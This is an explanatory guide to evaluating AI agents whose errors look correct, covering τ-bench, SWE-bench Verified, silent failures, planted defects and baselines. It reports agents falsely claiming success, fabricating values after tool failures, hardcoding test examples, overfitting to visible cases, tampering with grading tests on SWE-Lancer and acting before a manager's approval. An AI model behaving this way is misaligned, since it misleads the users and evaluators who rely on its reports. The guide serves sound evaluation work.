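# How to evaluate AI agents that make plausible errors

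## What is a plausible error, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps to complete a task, such as repairing software, handling a customer request or writing a research summary. It uses tools to act on files, databases or websites. Evaluators give an agent tasks and score the results. A plausible error is a wrong result with the form, fluency and range of a right one, so nothing in it shows that it is wrong. The agent can finish the task and report success, and the result can look right to the customer, the program that scores it and the researcher who reads the scores.

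Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent to return a water bottle. The agent's model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, passes its requests to the order system, returns the replies, keeps track of the conversation and decides when to stop. One attempt at the return, from first message to last, is an episode, and the record of its messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory. A grader then scores the episode. The grader may be a set of software tests, a comparison of two databases, a simple rule or a second language model (an LLM judge). In this case, the grader can compare the order with the reference answer, which is the end state that the test designers consider correct: a return on file for the bottle, a refund to the right card and no other change. Many papers write "scaffold" for harness, "trial" for episode and "gold" for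 the reference answer.

The grader checks the database because the agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses flight booking as an example. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Two families of tests

The water bottle comes from a real test. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Each task has a database, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy that the agent must follow, and a customer whom a second language model plays from hidden instructions. There are 115 tasks in a web shop and 50 at an airline. In the bottle task the customer also wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest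 versions, will take whichever option saves more if only one is possible, and wants to hear both amounts. The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{action} \times r_{output}$$

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent's wording can otherwise vary.

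An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, so Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that k episodes of the same task all succeed. With n episodes of a task and c successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. Six successes in eight episodes give 75% for k = 1 and 15/28, about 54%, for k = 2. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, passed about 61% of the shop tasks at k = 1 and about 25% at k = 8.

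*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer has to act too. The agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the simulated customer's phone, for example, so it has to talk the customer through it. The grader checks the end state, such as whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues also counted the simulated customers' mistakes. The error rate was 40% in the original shop tasks, with 12% critical, and 16% in telecom, with 6% critical, where the state of the phone limits what the customer can do. Some failures on these tests may therefore be caused by the simulated customer. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, includes corrections to the shop, airline and telecom tasks, some of which had the wrong expected actions.

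The other test measures how well agents repair software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes its 500 tasks, which come from real issue reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code, and must edit the code to fix the problem. Unit tests that the agent never sees then grade the edit. These are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one. Some fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code, and check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. A repair counts only if it passes both groups. The test is called "Verified" because 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

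GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks in August 2024. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that hidden tests rejected correct repairs and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding widespread faults there too. SWE-bench Verified is no longer suitable for measuring the newest models, but it is still very useful for studying how graders go wrong, because so many people have examined its grader closely.

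### Crashes, visible errors and plausible errors

An agent refunding the water bottle can fail in three ways. It can crash with an error. It can give an answer that any reader would see is wrong, such as a refund of minus 54 dollars or a paragraph about office chairs. Or it can make a plausible error, such as writing that 45.04 dollars are on their way to the customer's card when the correct refund is 54.04. A reader would find either amount believable, and could believe the message even if no return existed.

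Developers report crashes in agents more often than incorrect output or silent failures. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, labelled bug reports about agents from the question site Stack Overflow and the code-hosting site GitHub. Crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub, and incorrect output made up 16.6% and 14.9%. Silent failures, in which the agent failed at a task and left no log of it, made up 1.6% and 5.6%. Silent failures may still be common, because developers can only report bugs they notice.

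Tests that check the database directly can reveal "false success", in which an agent reports a refund or a booking that the system does not contain. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that false success accounted for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, among agent designs that announce when they are done. At that rate, an agent that fails one task in ten would give a false report on about one task in thirteen. The share was higher on easier tasks, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. In programming, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts confirmed silent failures, in which code passes its unit tests but contains security faults. It found 170 in 1,030 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, about one in six, on two datasets chosen for their relevance to security.

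### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

Benchmarks show what happens when somebody is checking. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded what happened in ordinary use of one personal-assistant system. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs, among them overnight summaries of notes and papers that went out by chat message, and Wu had surrounded it with 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automatic checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026 it had 22 incidents in which something was failing while the automatic indicators stayed green. The silence lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by the way the error escaped notice:

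| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirk | 1 (plus 6 smaller events) | The code is right, but the production machine behaves differently from the development machine | An invalid character stopped a text tool on macOS, which killed the monitoring script for 7 days |
| B. Wrong design assumption | 4 | The code relies on a layout or format that production violates | A parser counted lines, the model left one out, and users received a separator mark as a title |
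| C. Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A layer of software drops the error or strips out its cause | An exhausted quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication | 4 | A model turns polluted input into confident false text | An invented industry crisis |
| E. Skipped step or blind diagnosis | 8 | Someone forgets a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the fault | A backup failed for 60 days while the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked normal |

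The invented crisis began with one malformed character in text from the web. The character broke a request to a language model halfway through, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote that error to the same channel the next program read its data from, so a cache that should have held findings from about 290 notes filled up with error messages. At the last step, another model, instructed to look for connections between fields, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user in a routine digest. Every component had worked as designed. The most important fix was three characters long and moved the log messages to a separate channel.

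Wu calls a system "fail-plausible" when it turns an internal error into output that is fluent, fitting and false. Engineers already knew of "gray failures", in which a cloud service degrades while its detectors report that it is healthy, so the observer gets no warning. A fail-plausible system also gives the observer false output that looks like normal service. This can happen even when no language model produces the output. In one case, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had run. The result passed casual inspection for weeks.

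Thousands of tests did not help, and in class B this was because the tests contained the same mistake as the code. One function looked for a file in three places, but production kept it somewhere else, so the function ran in a degraded mode for five days. Its unit tests passed throughout because their test files followed the same wrong layout. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the automatic audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught none in full and given partial warning of two. It would have missed 12 of the 15 because no check had ever covered that kind of fault. For 13 of the 15, the checks Wu added afterwards would block at least half of the same class of failure.

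A person caught about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or the previous day's analysis not having arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, but Wu points out that this figure is partly circular, because any failure the tests caught never became a silent incident. The 70% may be partly due to an unusually attentive owner.

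The percentages should not be assumed to hold for other systems. They come from one system on one computer, and its two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents without any independent check. Claude also helped to write the incident reports and drafted the paper. The collection includes only failures that someone eventually found, so nobody knows how long a failure can go unnoticed.

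The same mechanism probably occurs elsewhere. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports on agents whose tools failed. Depending on the prompt, they asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply indicated the failure, and agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the damage happens when the agent first receives faulty data and accepts it as good, before any retry. That is very close to what happened with the error messages in Wu's cache.

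Some scoring methods reward the fluency that hides the error. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of ROUGE, a common measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, so a summary with one wrong date or figure can still score very well.

### From ability to score

A benchmark score is meant to show that an agent has a particular ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions this depends on. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The paper's audit of ten popular benchmarks found problems with both.

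Each link is an "if and only if" claim, so it can fail in two ways. Task validity fails if the task has a shortcut. For example, some airline customers in τ-bench ask for changes that the policy forbids. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing will pass. Task validity also fails if the task is impossible, as when a website in the test limits the number of requests and locks out a capable agent.

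Outcome validity fails when the grader passes bad work, which lets plausible errors through. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still earn the full score. The grader can also reject good work. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. Anthropic describes a model that failed a τ²-bench task after it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the reference answer.

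A wrong score is also a kind of plausible error. If the test software cuts off the end of a long question without warning, as El Filali and Bedar describe, the model fails a question it never received in full, and the resulting percentage looks like any other.

Repeating the test does not fix this. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, it reads 72 every time, so the average of a hundred weighings is still 72. The scale has perfect reliability, which is the agreement of a measurement with itself on repetition, but it lacks construct validity, which is the agreement of a measurement with the thing it is meant to measure. A database comparison with a wrong reference answer likewise gives the same wrong verdict on the same end state every time. The τ-bench literature also uses "reliability" for a property of the agent, its consistency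 from one episode to the next.

A scale that adds two kilograms to everybody still shows correctly that one person is five kilograms heavier than another, but graders' errors are seldom so uniform. Unit tests that miss half-finished repairs raise the score of an agent that produces many of them but not the score of an agent that finishes the job, which can reverse the ranking of the two.

An evaluator can address these problems in four ways. First, they can design the test so that a plausible error and a right answer produce different, checkable results. Second, they can set baselines that show how much of the score a system without the ability would earn anyway. Third, they can try the grader and the software around it on cases with known answers. Fourth, when one agent scores higher than another, they can change one thing at a time and measure how much the score varies between identical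 runs before attributing the difference to any cause.

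## How do you build a test that exposes a plausible error?

A test exposes a plausible error only if the error changes something the grader measures. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer to expect 45.04 dollars when the correct refund is 54.04. The grader catches this error if it compares the amount with the correct refund, but not if it accepts any positive amount. That comparison is easy to set up for a single refund. It is much harder when the agent produces a whole computer model or does a day of office work, because the result can be wrong in hundreds of ways that all look fine.

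### An independent reference

An evaluator can have someone other than the agent do the same job, then compare the two results. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) did this for models of factories in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. Engineers plan production lines with simulation models that jump from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing, and calculate how much the line produces and how busy everything is. An expert usually builds such a model, but in this study an agent built it from a short written description, in a simulator called SimuLean, without human help.

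One of the 18 tasks describes four machines in a row, with room for three parts between neighbours, and gives the average processing times. The agent has to find the hourly output and each machine's utilisation, the share of time it is busy. Other tasks add shared operators, forklifts, changes to an existing model, or data from real production lines.

The two researchers built a reference model for every task. After each attempt, their software ran the agent's model and the reference 100 times each and compared the averages, without using the agent's report. Output and utilisation had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%, with the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference inside the margin. If an agent's model produced 3% too much, with an interval from 1% to 5.5%, it failed because the interval extended past 5%. A noisy comparison could therefore make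 the agent's model fail, whereas an ordinary test for a difference would pass it.

Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%), usually in about two minutes. Two attempts hit a limit on the amount of text Claude could process, and the other 13 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. The pattern was the same in a larger set of 243 attempts, which included a second AI model and some reduced toolsets. Of these, 207 produced valid models, 6 hit the text limit and 30 produced models that ran without crashing but gave wrong answers.

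Half of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake, made in a task where an operator serves two stations and takes a break. The agents stopped the stations for the break but not the operator. A part that was on a station when the break began stayed there unfinished, with the operator still assigned to it, so the simulator counted the break as work. As a result, the operator appeared to be busy 94% of the time, when the correct figure was 88%.

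This looked right because work stopped during the break, as it should, and 94% is a believable figure for a busy worker. The number of parts and the queue lengths were also correct, so comparing them with the real line would have shown a match. But the six-point error amounts to 29 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which could easily matter to someone deciding whether to hire a second operator.

Nine more errors came from a task that said demand "has doubled", although the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled demand again. In the other six errors, agents confused time units, added a priority rule that nobody had requested, or modelled a forklift's work differently from the description.

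The main weakness of a reference is that it can also be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also had agents rebuild a published, expert-made model of a workshop that welds parts of offshore wind foundations. In the original model, each foundation took 4.84 working days. Three versions that agents wrote from scratch in Python agreed closely with each other, at 5.11 to 5.14 days, but not with the original. The researchers found that the original caused the gap by reserving the wrong crane during one assembly step. The corrected version gave 4.98 days, and nine newly built models came within 0.4% of that figure. Before the correction, the agent-built models closest to the published figure came from agents that said they had simplified some of the rules.

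Disagreement between independent versions is a good reason to investigate both. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, especially when the attempts come from the same model. For example, the nine attempts that doubled the demand twice agreed with each other.

### Properties that any correct answer must have

Building a reference takes expert time, and for many tasks nobody has one. An evaluator may still know something that must be true of every correct answer. In a factory model, parts cannot vanish between machines. Over a long run, the model must also obey Little's law,

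$$L = \lambda W$$

where L is the average number of parts in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive and W is the average time each one spends there. If ten parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, there must be five in the system on average. A model that reports eight contains an error, whatever the true figures are.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote eight behavioural checks of this kind and ran them on all 243 models. The checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors, along with 21 of the 207 valid models. The best check, which required that no worker be busy while the station they serve is stopped, caught all 15 operator-break errors without a false alarm. The check based on Little's law flagged the sixteenth error, a different fault, by luck, because the law is unreliable over a short run. That unreliability also caused most of the false alarms. The researchers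 wrote the checks after seeing how agents failed, so they treat 16 out of 30 as an upper bound.

Checks like these cannot catch an agent whose model is consistent but describes a different factory from the one specified. In two attempts, the agent read minutes as hours. It found the same best arrangement of storage space as the reference but reported an output 60 times too low. Little's law cannot detect this error, because throughput (λ) is 60 times too small and time in the system (W) is 60 times too large, so their product, the number of items in the system (L), is unchanged. The models with twice the intended demand were also consistent. Someone has to compare such models with the specification or a reference to find the error.

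A property can also connect the answers to two related questions. Testing this kind of property is called metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as checking a relation between several runs when nobody can say whether a single output is correct. For example, if a customer rewords a request to return the water bottle, the database should end up in the same state. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) found 191 such relations for language tasks in a search of 1,024 papers. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models that are now old, with mixed results.

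An agent that makes the same mistake on both versions of the input passes a metamorphic test. When the answers differ, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. In an example from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a model had to say whether one statement follows from another. It answered "neutral" to the first version and "entailment" to the second. "Neutral" was correct, because nothing in the text showed that the man it described was performing. The paper also found that some false alarms are unavoidable, for instance when a rewording changes the meaning and the answer should change too.

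### Planted defects

Nobody has a list of the errors a check missed, so to learn how many it misses, an evaluator plants known errors in correct material and counts how many the check finds. Software engineers have tested their tests this way since the late 1970s and call it mutation testing.

SimuLean has a built-in gate that builds each model, runs it briefly and rejects it if the run ends in an error or gets stuck. The gate had stopped none of the agents' models. To find out why, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira seeded 45 defects into correct models:

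| Check | Silent errors flagged (of 30) | Valid models flagged (of 207) | Seeded defects flagged (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run gate | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with the reference | 30, by definition | 0, by definition | 32 |

The four defects that the gate rejected were all missing connections that jammed the line. Models with wrong routes, units or capacities still ran. The behavioural checks caught 24% of the defects here, compared with 53% of the agents' own errors, as one would expect of checks written with particular errors in mind. Even the reference comparison missed 13 defects, some of which may have been too small to push any measured quantity outside its margin.

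Planted defects can also test an agent whose job is to find errors. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each model. In one copy, the predicted risk was too low for a subgroup of patients. In another, the effect of a known risk factor was reversed. In the third, the predicted risk jumped at a point with no medical meaning. The flaws were large. For example, the subgroup flaw would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

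GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send a model invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see inside the model. The prompt didn't mention that any flaws had been planted. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models, or 96%.

Those 72 runs contain less information than their number suggests. The three audits of a model always agreed: the agent found the flaw every time in 23 models and never in the remaining one. Repeating the audit therefore added nothing about how the agent would do on a new flaw. The usual correction divides the number of runs n by a factor that depends on the number of runs per model, m, and the correlation between them, ρ:

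$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1 + (3-1)\times 1} = 24$$

With an effective sample of 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. If the 72 runs had been independent, the interval would have started at 88%. The agent missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

A plain script with no language model found all 24 flaws. The people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, so the comparison with the agent was uneven. But the agent's prompt also named the three kinds, so the experiment didn't test how well an agent would find a kind of flaw that nobody had told it about, which is where an agent would be more useful than a script.

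The eight clean models were just as informative. An auditor that reports everything finds every planted flaw, so a detection rate means little without a count of false reports. The agent listed an average of 10 problems per run on the flawed models and 17 on the clean ones. It nearly always listed the planted flaw first, but on the clean models the first problem listed passed Liu and Yang's check in only 6 of 24 runs. A hospital that acted on the first item would often have made unnecessary changes to a sound model.

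A more basic weakness of planted defects is that somebody has to choose them. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, studied agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. They had noticed that one model was giving correct values, and so passing a check of the value alone, without ever opening the datasheet. A setting that forced its output into a fixed format had also blocked its tools, so it invented the source text.

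Ye and Lin then wrote a detector with two rules. It flags a run if the agent never navigated the document, or if it navigated but never used the search or table tools that would let it cross-check what it found. To test the detector, they produced 50 faulty runs by removing either the navigation tools or the cross-checking tools, and they set the final value to a correct one. The detector caught all 50. This result was almost guaranteed because the planted faults removed exactly the tool calls that the rules check for, and Ye and Lin call it recall "by construction".

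Ye and Lin also ran a harder test in which the tools worked normally but returned either nothing or the wrong datasheet. In 100 such runs, the agents mostly declined to answer. They gave eight answers, all wrong, six of which they had copied accurately from the wrong document. One agent gave a row about a motor driver as the operating temperature of a light sensor. Rules that only check whether an agent used its tools cannot catch this kind of error, and Ye and Lin have not measured how often it happens in practice.

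The more useful result is that the detector raised no flags on 207 clean runs, though these cover only 25 different facts. Counting each fact once puts the false-alarm rate below about 11% with 95% confidence, whereas treating all 207 runs as independent would put it below 1.4%.

### Near misses, and tasks where the agent should hold back

Near misses, cases that are right except in the one respect that matters, test a grader better than a crude fault such as a missing tool. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 workdays in which an agent holds a job, receives email and chat messages, and deals with colleagues played by language models. The work is simple but depends on other people, and the tasks have 566 checks in total. For each task, the researchers scripted one correct workday, which must pass every check, and about seven wrong ones (690 in all), each of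 which must fail the checks written for it.

In one task the agent is a financial analyst. A senior colleague in marketing wants it to confirm that a dashboard figure is wrong before she writes to the chief executive at 10:00. The only person who knows how the company calculates the figure is busy until 11:00, when he explains that the figure is right. In one of the scripted wrong workdays, the analyst replies "Most likely yes". This makes a good test case because many readers would consider the answer careful. For 92.8% of the checks, at least one scripted wrong workday fails the check. For the other 40 or so, nobody has shown that the check would catch an error.

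In that task the right answer was to hold back. Tests of agents mostly reward action, so they can miss agents that do too much. In CoworkerBench, 28.6% of the checks require the agent not to do something. One task puts the agent in charge of a television station's schedule on a day when a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, passed every check in one of its three attempts. In the other two it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed, and in one of those the offer was its only mistake. Five language models read the records of those two attempts without seeing the checks, and all of them approved the work every time.

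When the researchers gave models more reasoning effort, failures to take a required action fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%. A test that checked only required actions would have overstated the improvement. A test that checks only whether an agent holds back has the opposite problem, because an agent can pass it by doing nothing. The advertiser check avoids this by also requiring the agent to write to the advertiser by 6:30 p.m.

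The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so these pass rates do not estimate how often agents fail in offices.

### When is a failed check the agent's fault?

The harder a test is, the more likely it is that some failures come from the test. Barres and colleagues set out five conditions that must hold before a failed check counts against the agent. The advertiser task shows how each of them works:

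| Condition | What must be true | In the advertiser task |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable | The agent could have found out what was expected | A contract in the agent's files says that replacement slots go through the sales manager |
| Achievable | The agent could have done it in the test as built | The scripted correct workday passes: the agent says the 9:00 show is off and that the sales manager will call |
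| Discriminating | The check fails the behaviour it names and passes acceptable alternatives | Promising "next Thursday at 9:30" fails, while saying the station will be in touch about a new date passes |
| Posed | The situation actually arose in this attempt | The advertiser's email has to arrive at 16:05, and the attempt is void if a scripted event doesn't happen |
| Decidable | The record is enough to settle the question | The grader has to quote its evidence, and a program confirms that the quotation exists |

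Evaluators can test the first three conditions before they use a task, but must check the last two after every attempt. The conditions divide task validity and outcome validity into smaller parts that are easier to verify, and "posed" adds a requirement that matters only when a test contains simulated people or scheduled events. They also help diagnose older tests. For example, the SWE-bench Verified task with the hidden function name `get_annotation` fails the first condition.

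Knowability is the hardest to verify because a person has to judge whether the contract's wording makes the expectation clear. A program can confirm only that the contract exists and that the agent can open it. The factory tasks show how much wording can matter. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistake in three attempts at writing the operator-break simulation in Python. Its instructions defined utilisation as time "busy working on a part", which an agent would hardly take to include a break, though the different software may also have helped. Someone using the test has to decide whether working out that definition unaided is part of the skill being tested.

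### Held-out tasks

An agent can also look good because its developers, or the agent itself, fitted it to the test. The usual protection is to score it on tasks that nobody used during development. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores can differ between the two kinds of task. They asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers in PDF form. Each coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases on which it could try out its work as it went. The researchers then tested the finished agent on six unseen cases.

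Eleven of the finished agents had scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of the eleven, the coding agent had written its two examples into the program.

Some of that drop occurred because the unseen cases also covered parts of the written requirement that the examples left out, so an agent that lacked those parts lost points even if it wasn't fitted to the examples. A cleaner comparison comes from tasks in which the coding agents improved an existing agent and both sets of cases came from one pool. The average gain there was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Even this gap may be partly luck, because the software kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence of fitting. On one benchmark,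 two coding agents used keywords to sort tasks into ready-made recipes for the categories they had seen. They gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost about 15 points each on the unseen ones.

It makes sense to show agents a few examples and score them on the rest, because examples help explain what the customer wants. In a smaller experiment, coding agents with no examples built PDF translators that scored zero, while those with two examples averaged 34.3. Two further examples made no difference. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) does something similar for scientific software. It keeps its private tests outside the agent's workspace and reports public and private scores separately, so readers can see the gap.

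A lower score on held-out tasks doesn't prove that an agent's tools were fitted to the other tasks. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira set aside 4 of their 18 tasks while they designed the agent's tools, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the tasks' text so that any later change would show. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 77 of 84 attempts on the main tasks and 16 of 24 on the held-out ones. All eight held-out failures came from two tasks. Six were on the doubled-demand task, whose ambiguous wording probably explains the lower score.

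### Criteria fixed before the runs

Researchers who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that suits them. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira fixed their 5% and 15% margins before the main runs, so they could not later widen the 5% margin on the average to 7%, which would have been enough for the operator-break models to pass.

Fixed criteria can show researchers that their own expectations were wrong, as happened in Liu and Yang's audit. They predicted in writing that at most 10% of the agent's reported problems would fail their check, but 60% failed. A second analysis found that most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to meet the threshold, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find at all. They published this analysis, labelled it as done afterwards, and kept the 60%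 as the main result. Because they stored their plan in a private repository, outsiders have to trust them about the dates.

Liu and Yang also reviewed their whole set-up before the first run. They found that the tool's error messages could reveal the code that added the planted flaw, and fixed this in time. Ye and Lin discovered late that their prompts had been leaking the correct answers to the agents. They closed the leak and repeated every experiment, but this could not undo their choice of test questions and some of their pass marks, which they had made while the leak was open.

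## What should an agent have to beat?

Even a carefully built test gives some credit to systems that lack the ability it is meant to measure. To find out how much, an evaluator runs a minimal baseline, which is the simplest system that could earn a score on the test, under the same conditions as the agent. What counts as simplest depends on what someone claims for the agent, so it helps to think of baselines as a ladder:

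| Baseline | What it does | What the evaluator can rule out if the agent clearly beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Ends the episode at once | The starting state already counts as success |
| Guess | Picks an answer at random, or always gives the commonest one | The possible answers are few or predictable |
| Fixed script | Runs the same steps every time, without a language model | Ordinary software could do the task |
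| One model call | Sends the task to the agent's own model once, without tools | The model could already do it without a harness |
| Repeated calls at equal cost | Spends the agent's whole budget on fresh attempts | The agent won only by spending more |
| Minimal harness | Gives the model a few basic tools and a simple loop | Any access to tools would have done as well |
| Person with ordinary tools | Does the job the way people do it today | The agent is no better than current practice |

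Few evaluations need all seven. A shop choosing software cares most about the comparisons with the script and the person. Researchers who say their harness helps a model plan have to beat repeated calls and a minimal harness such as mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. The do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run, so there is rarely a reason to leave it out.

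### An agent that does nothing

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that the policy doesn't allow one, and refuse. This is one of the tasks whose reference answer is an unchanged database, and the agent's messages don't have to include any particular text.

Now suppose an agent returns an empty response and stops. It passes both of τ-bench's checks without looking up the ticket or reading the policy. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. An ordinary agent's pass^k falls as k grows, but because the do-nothing agent responds the same way every time, its pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% for any k.

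The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful. Its score of 35% means it passed 17.5 tasks in an average run. If those were all tasks that require a change to the database, it completed 56% of the 31 tasks of that kind, but if they were all refusals, it completed none of the 31. An evaluator can show where the agent fell in that range by reporting the two groups separately. Checking that the agent told the customer why it refused would be better still, much as CoworkerBench's advertiser check requires a message as well as restraint.

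Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that outputs all the data it can reach. It passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because a few tasks only require a short piece of text, such as "4", somewhere in the messages. A random reply could also pass some of these.

Evaluators can correct for guessing with simple arithmetic. If an agent knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives

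$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

An agent that scores 40% on four-option questions can answer about (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of them without guessing. The same correction would be wrong with the do-nothing agent's score in place of the 25%, because an agent that tries to help can lose points that the do-nothing agent keeps, for instance by granting a forbidden refund, and so score below it.

An agent can also score points without doing the work by tampering with the grading. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance software jobs, without completing any of them, because it could alter the tests that graded its work. A do-nothing agent would not have revealed this fault, so the evaluator also has to try an agent that tampers with the grading.

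Zhu and colleagues found few such checks in the ten benchmarks they audited. Six had published results for people or another comparison without AI, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had published a score for something like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

### Ordinary software and ordinary tuning

The next candidate baseline is the method people used before agents. In Liu and Yang's clinical audit, a plain script matched the language model. Comparing against the older method matters even more when an agent's reported gain could have come from a routine that engineers automated years ago.

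*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) asked agents to improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks, including forecasting forest carbon and finding cones on Mars. Each agent had eight high-end processors for 12 hours and no access to the test data. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published results by 10.4% on average.

Some or all of this could have come from tuning. A machine-learning model has settings that its developers choose, such as how large a correction it makes at each training step, and standard programs can search for better values. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the same agent with the same hardware and time, but allowed it only to tune existing settings with standard search methods. It could not change the model's design or its training objective. They did this on six benchmarks, where they also had four unrestricted runs each:

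| Benchmark | Had the original developers tuned the model? | Gain from tuning alone | Average unrestricted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Yes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | Yes | 4.6% | 47.9% |

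Tuning doesn't explain the three largest gains. On PFDelta, the unrestricted runs varied widely, but even the worst gained 29.4%. On ATAT, the unrestricted runs showed little or no gain, ranging from −0.3% to 0.9%. Tuning accounted for nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the two benchmarks whose developers had used fixed settings. Six benchmarks are too few to be sure of a pattern, but it makes sense that a second round of tuning would achieve less than the first. Across the full set, the developers had already tuned 10 of the 20 starting models.

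An agent can beat the tuning baseline without any scientific insight. The gain on Mars-Bench came mainly from swapping in a stronger image model, which an engineer who knew nothing about Mars might also try. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from familiar engineering.

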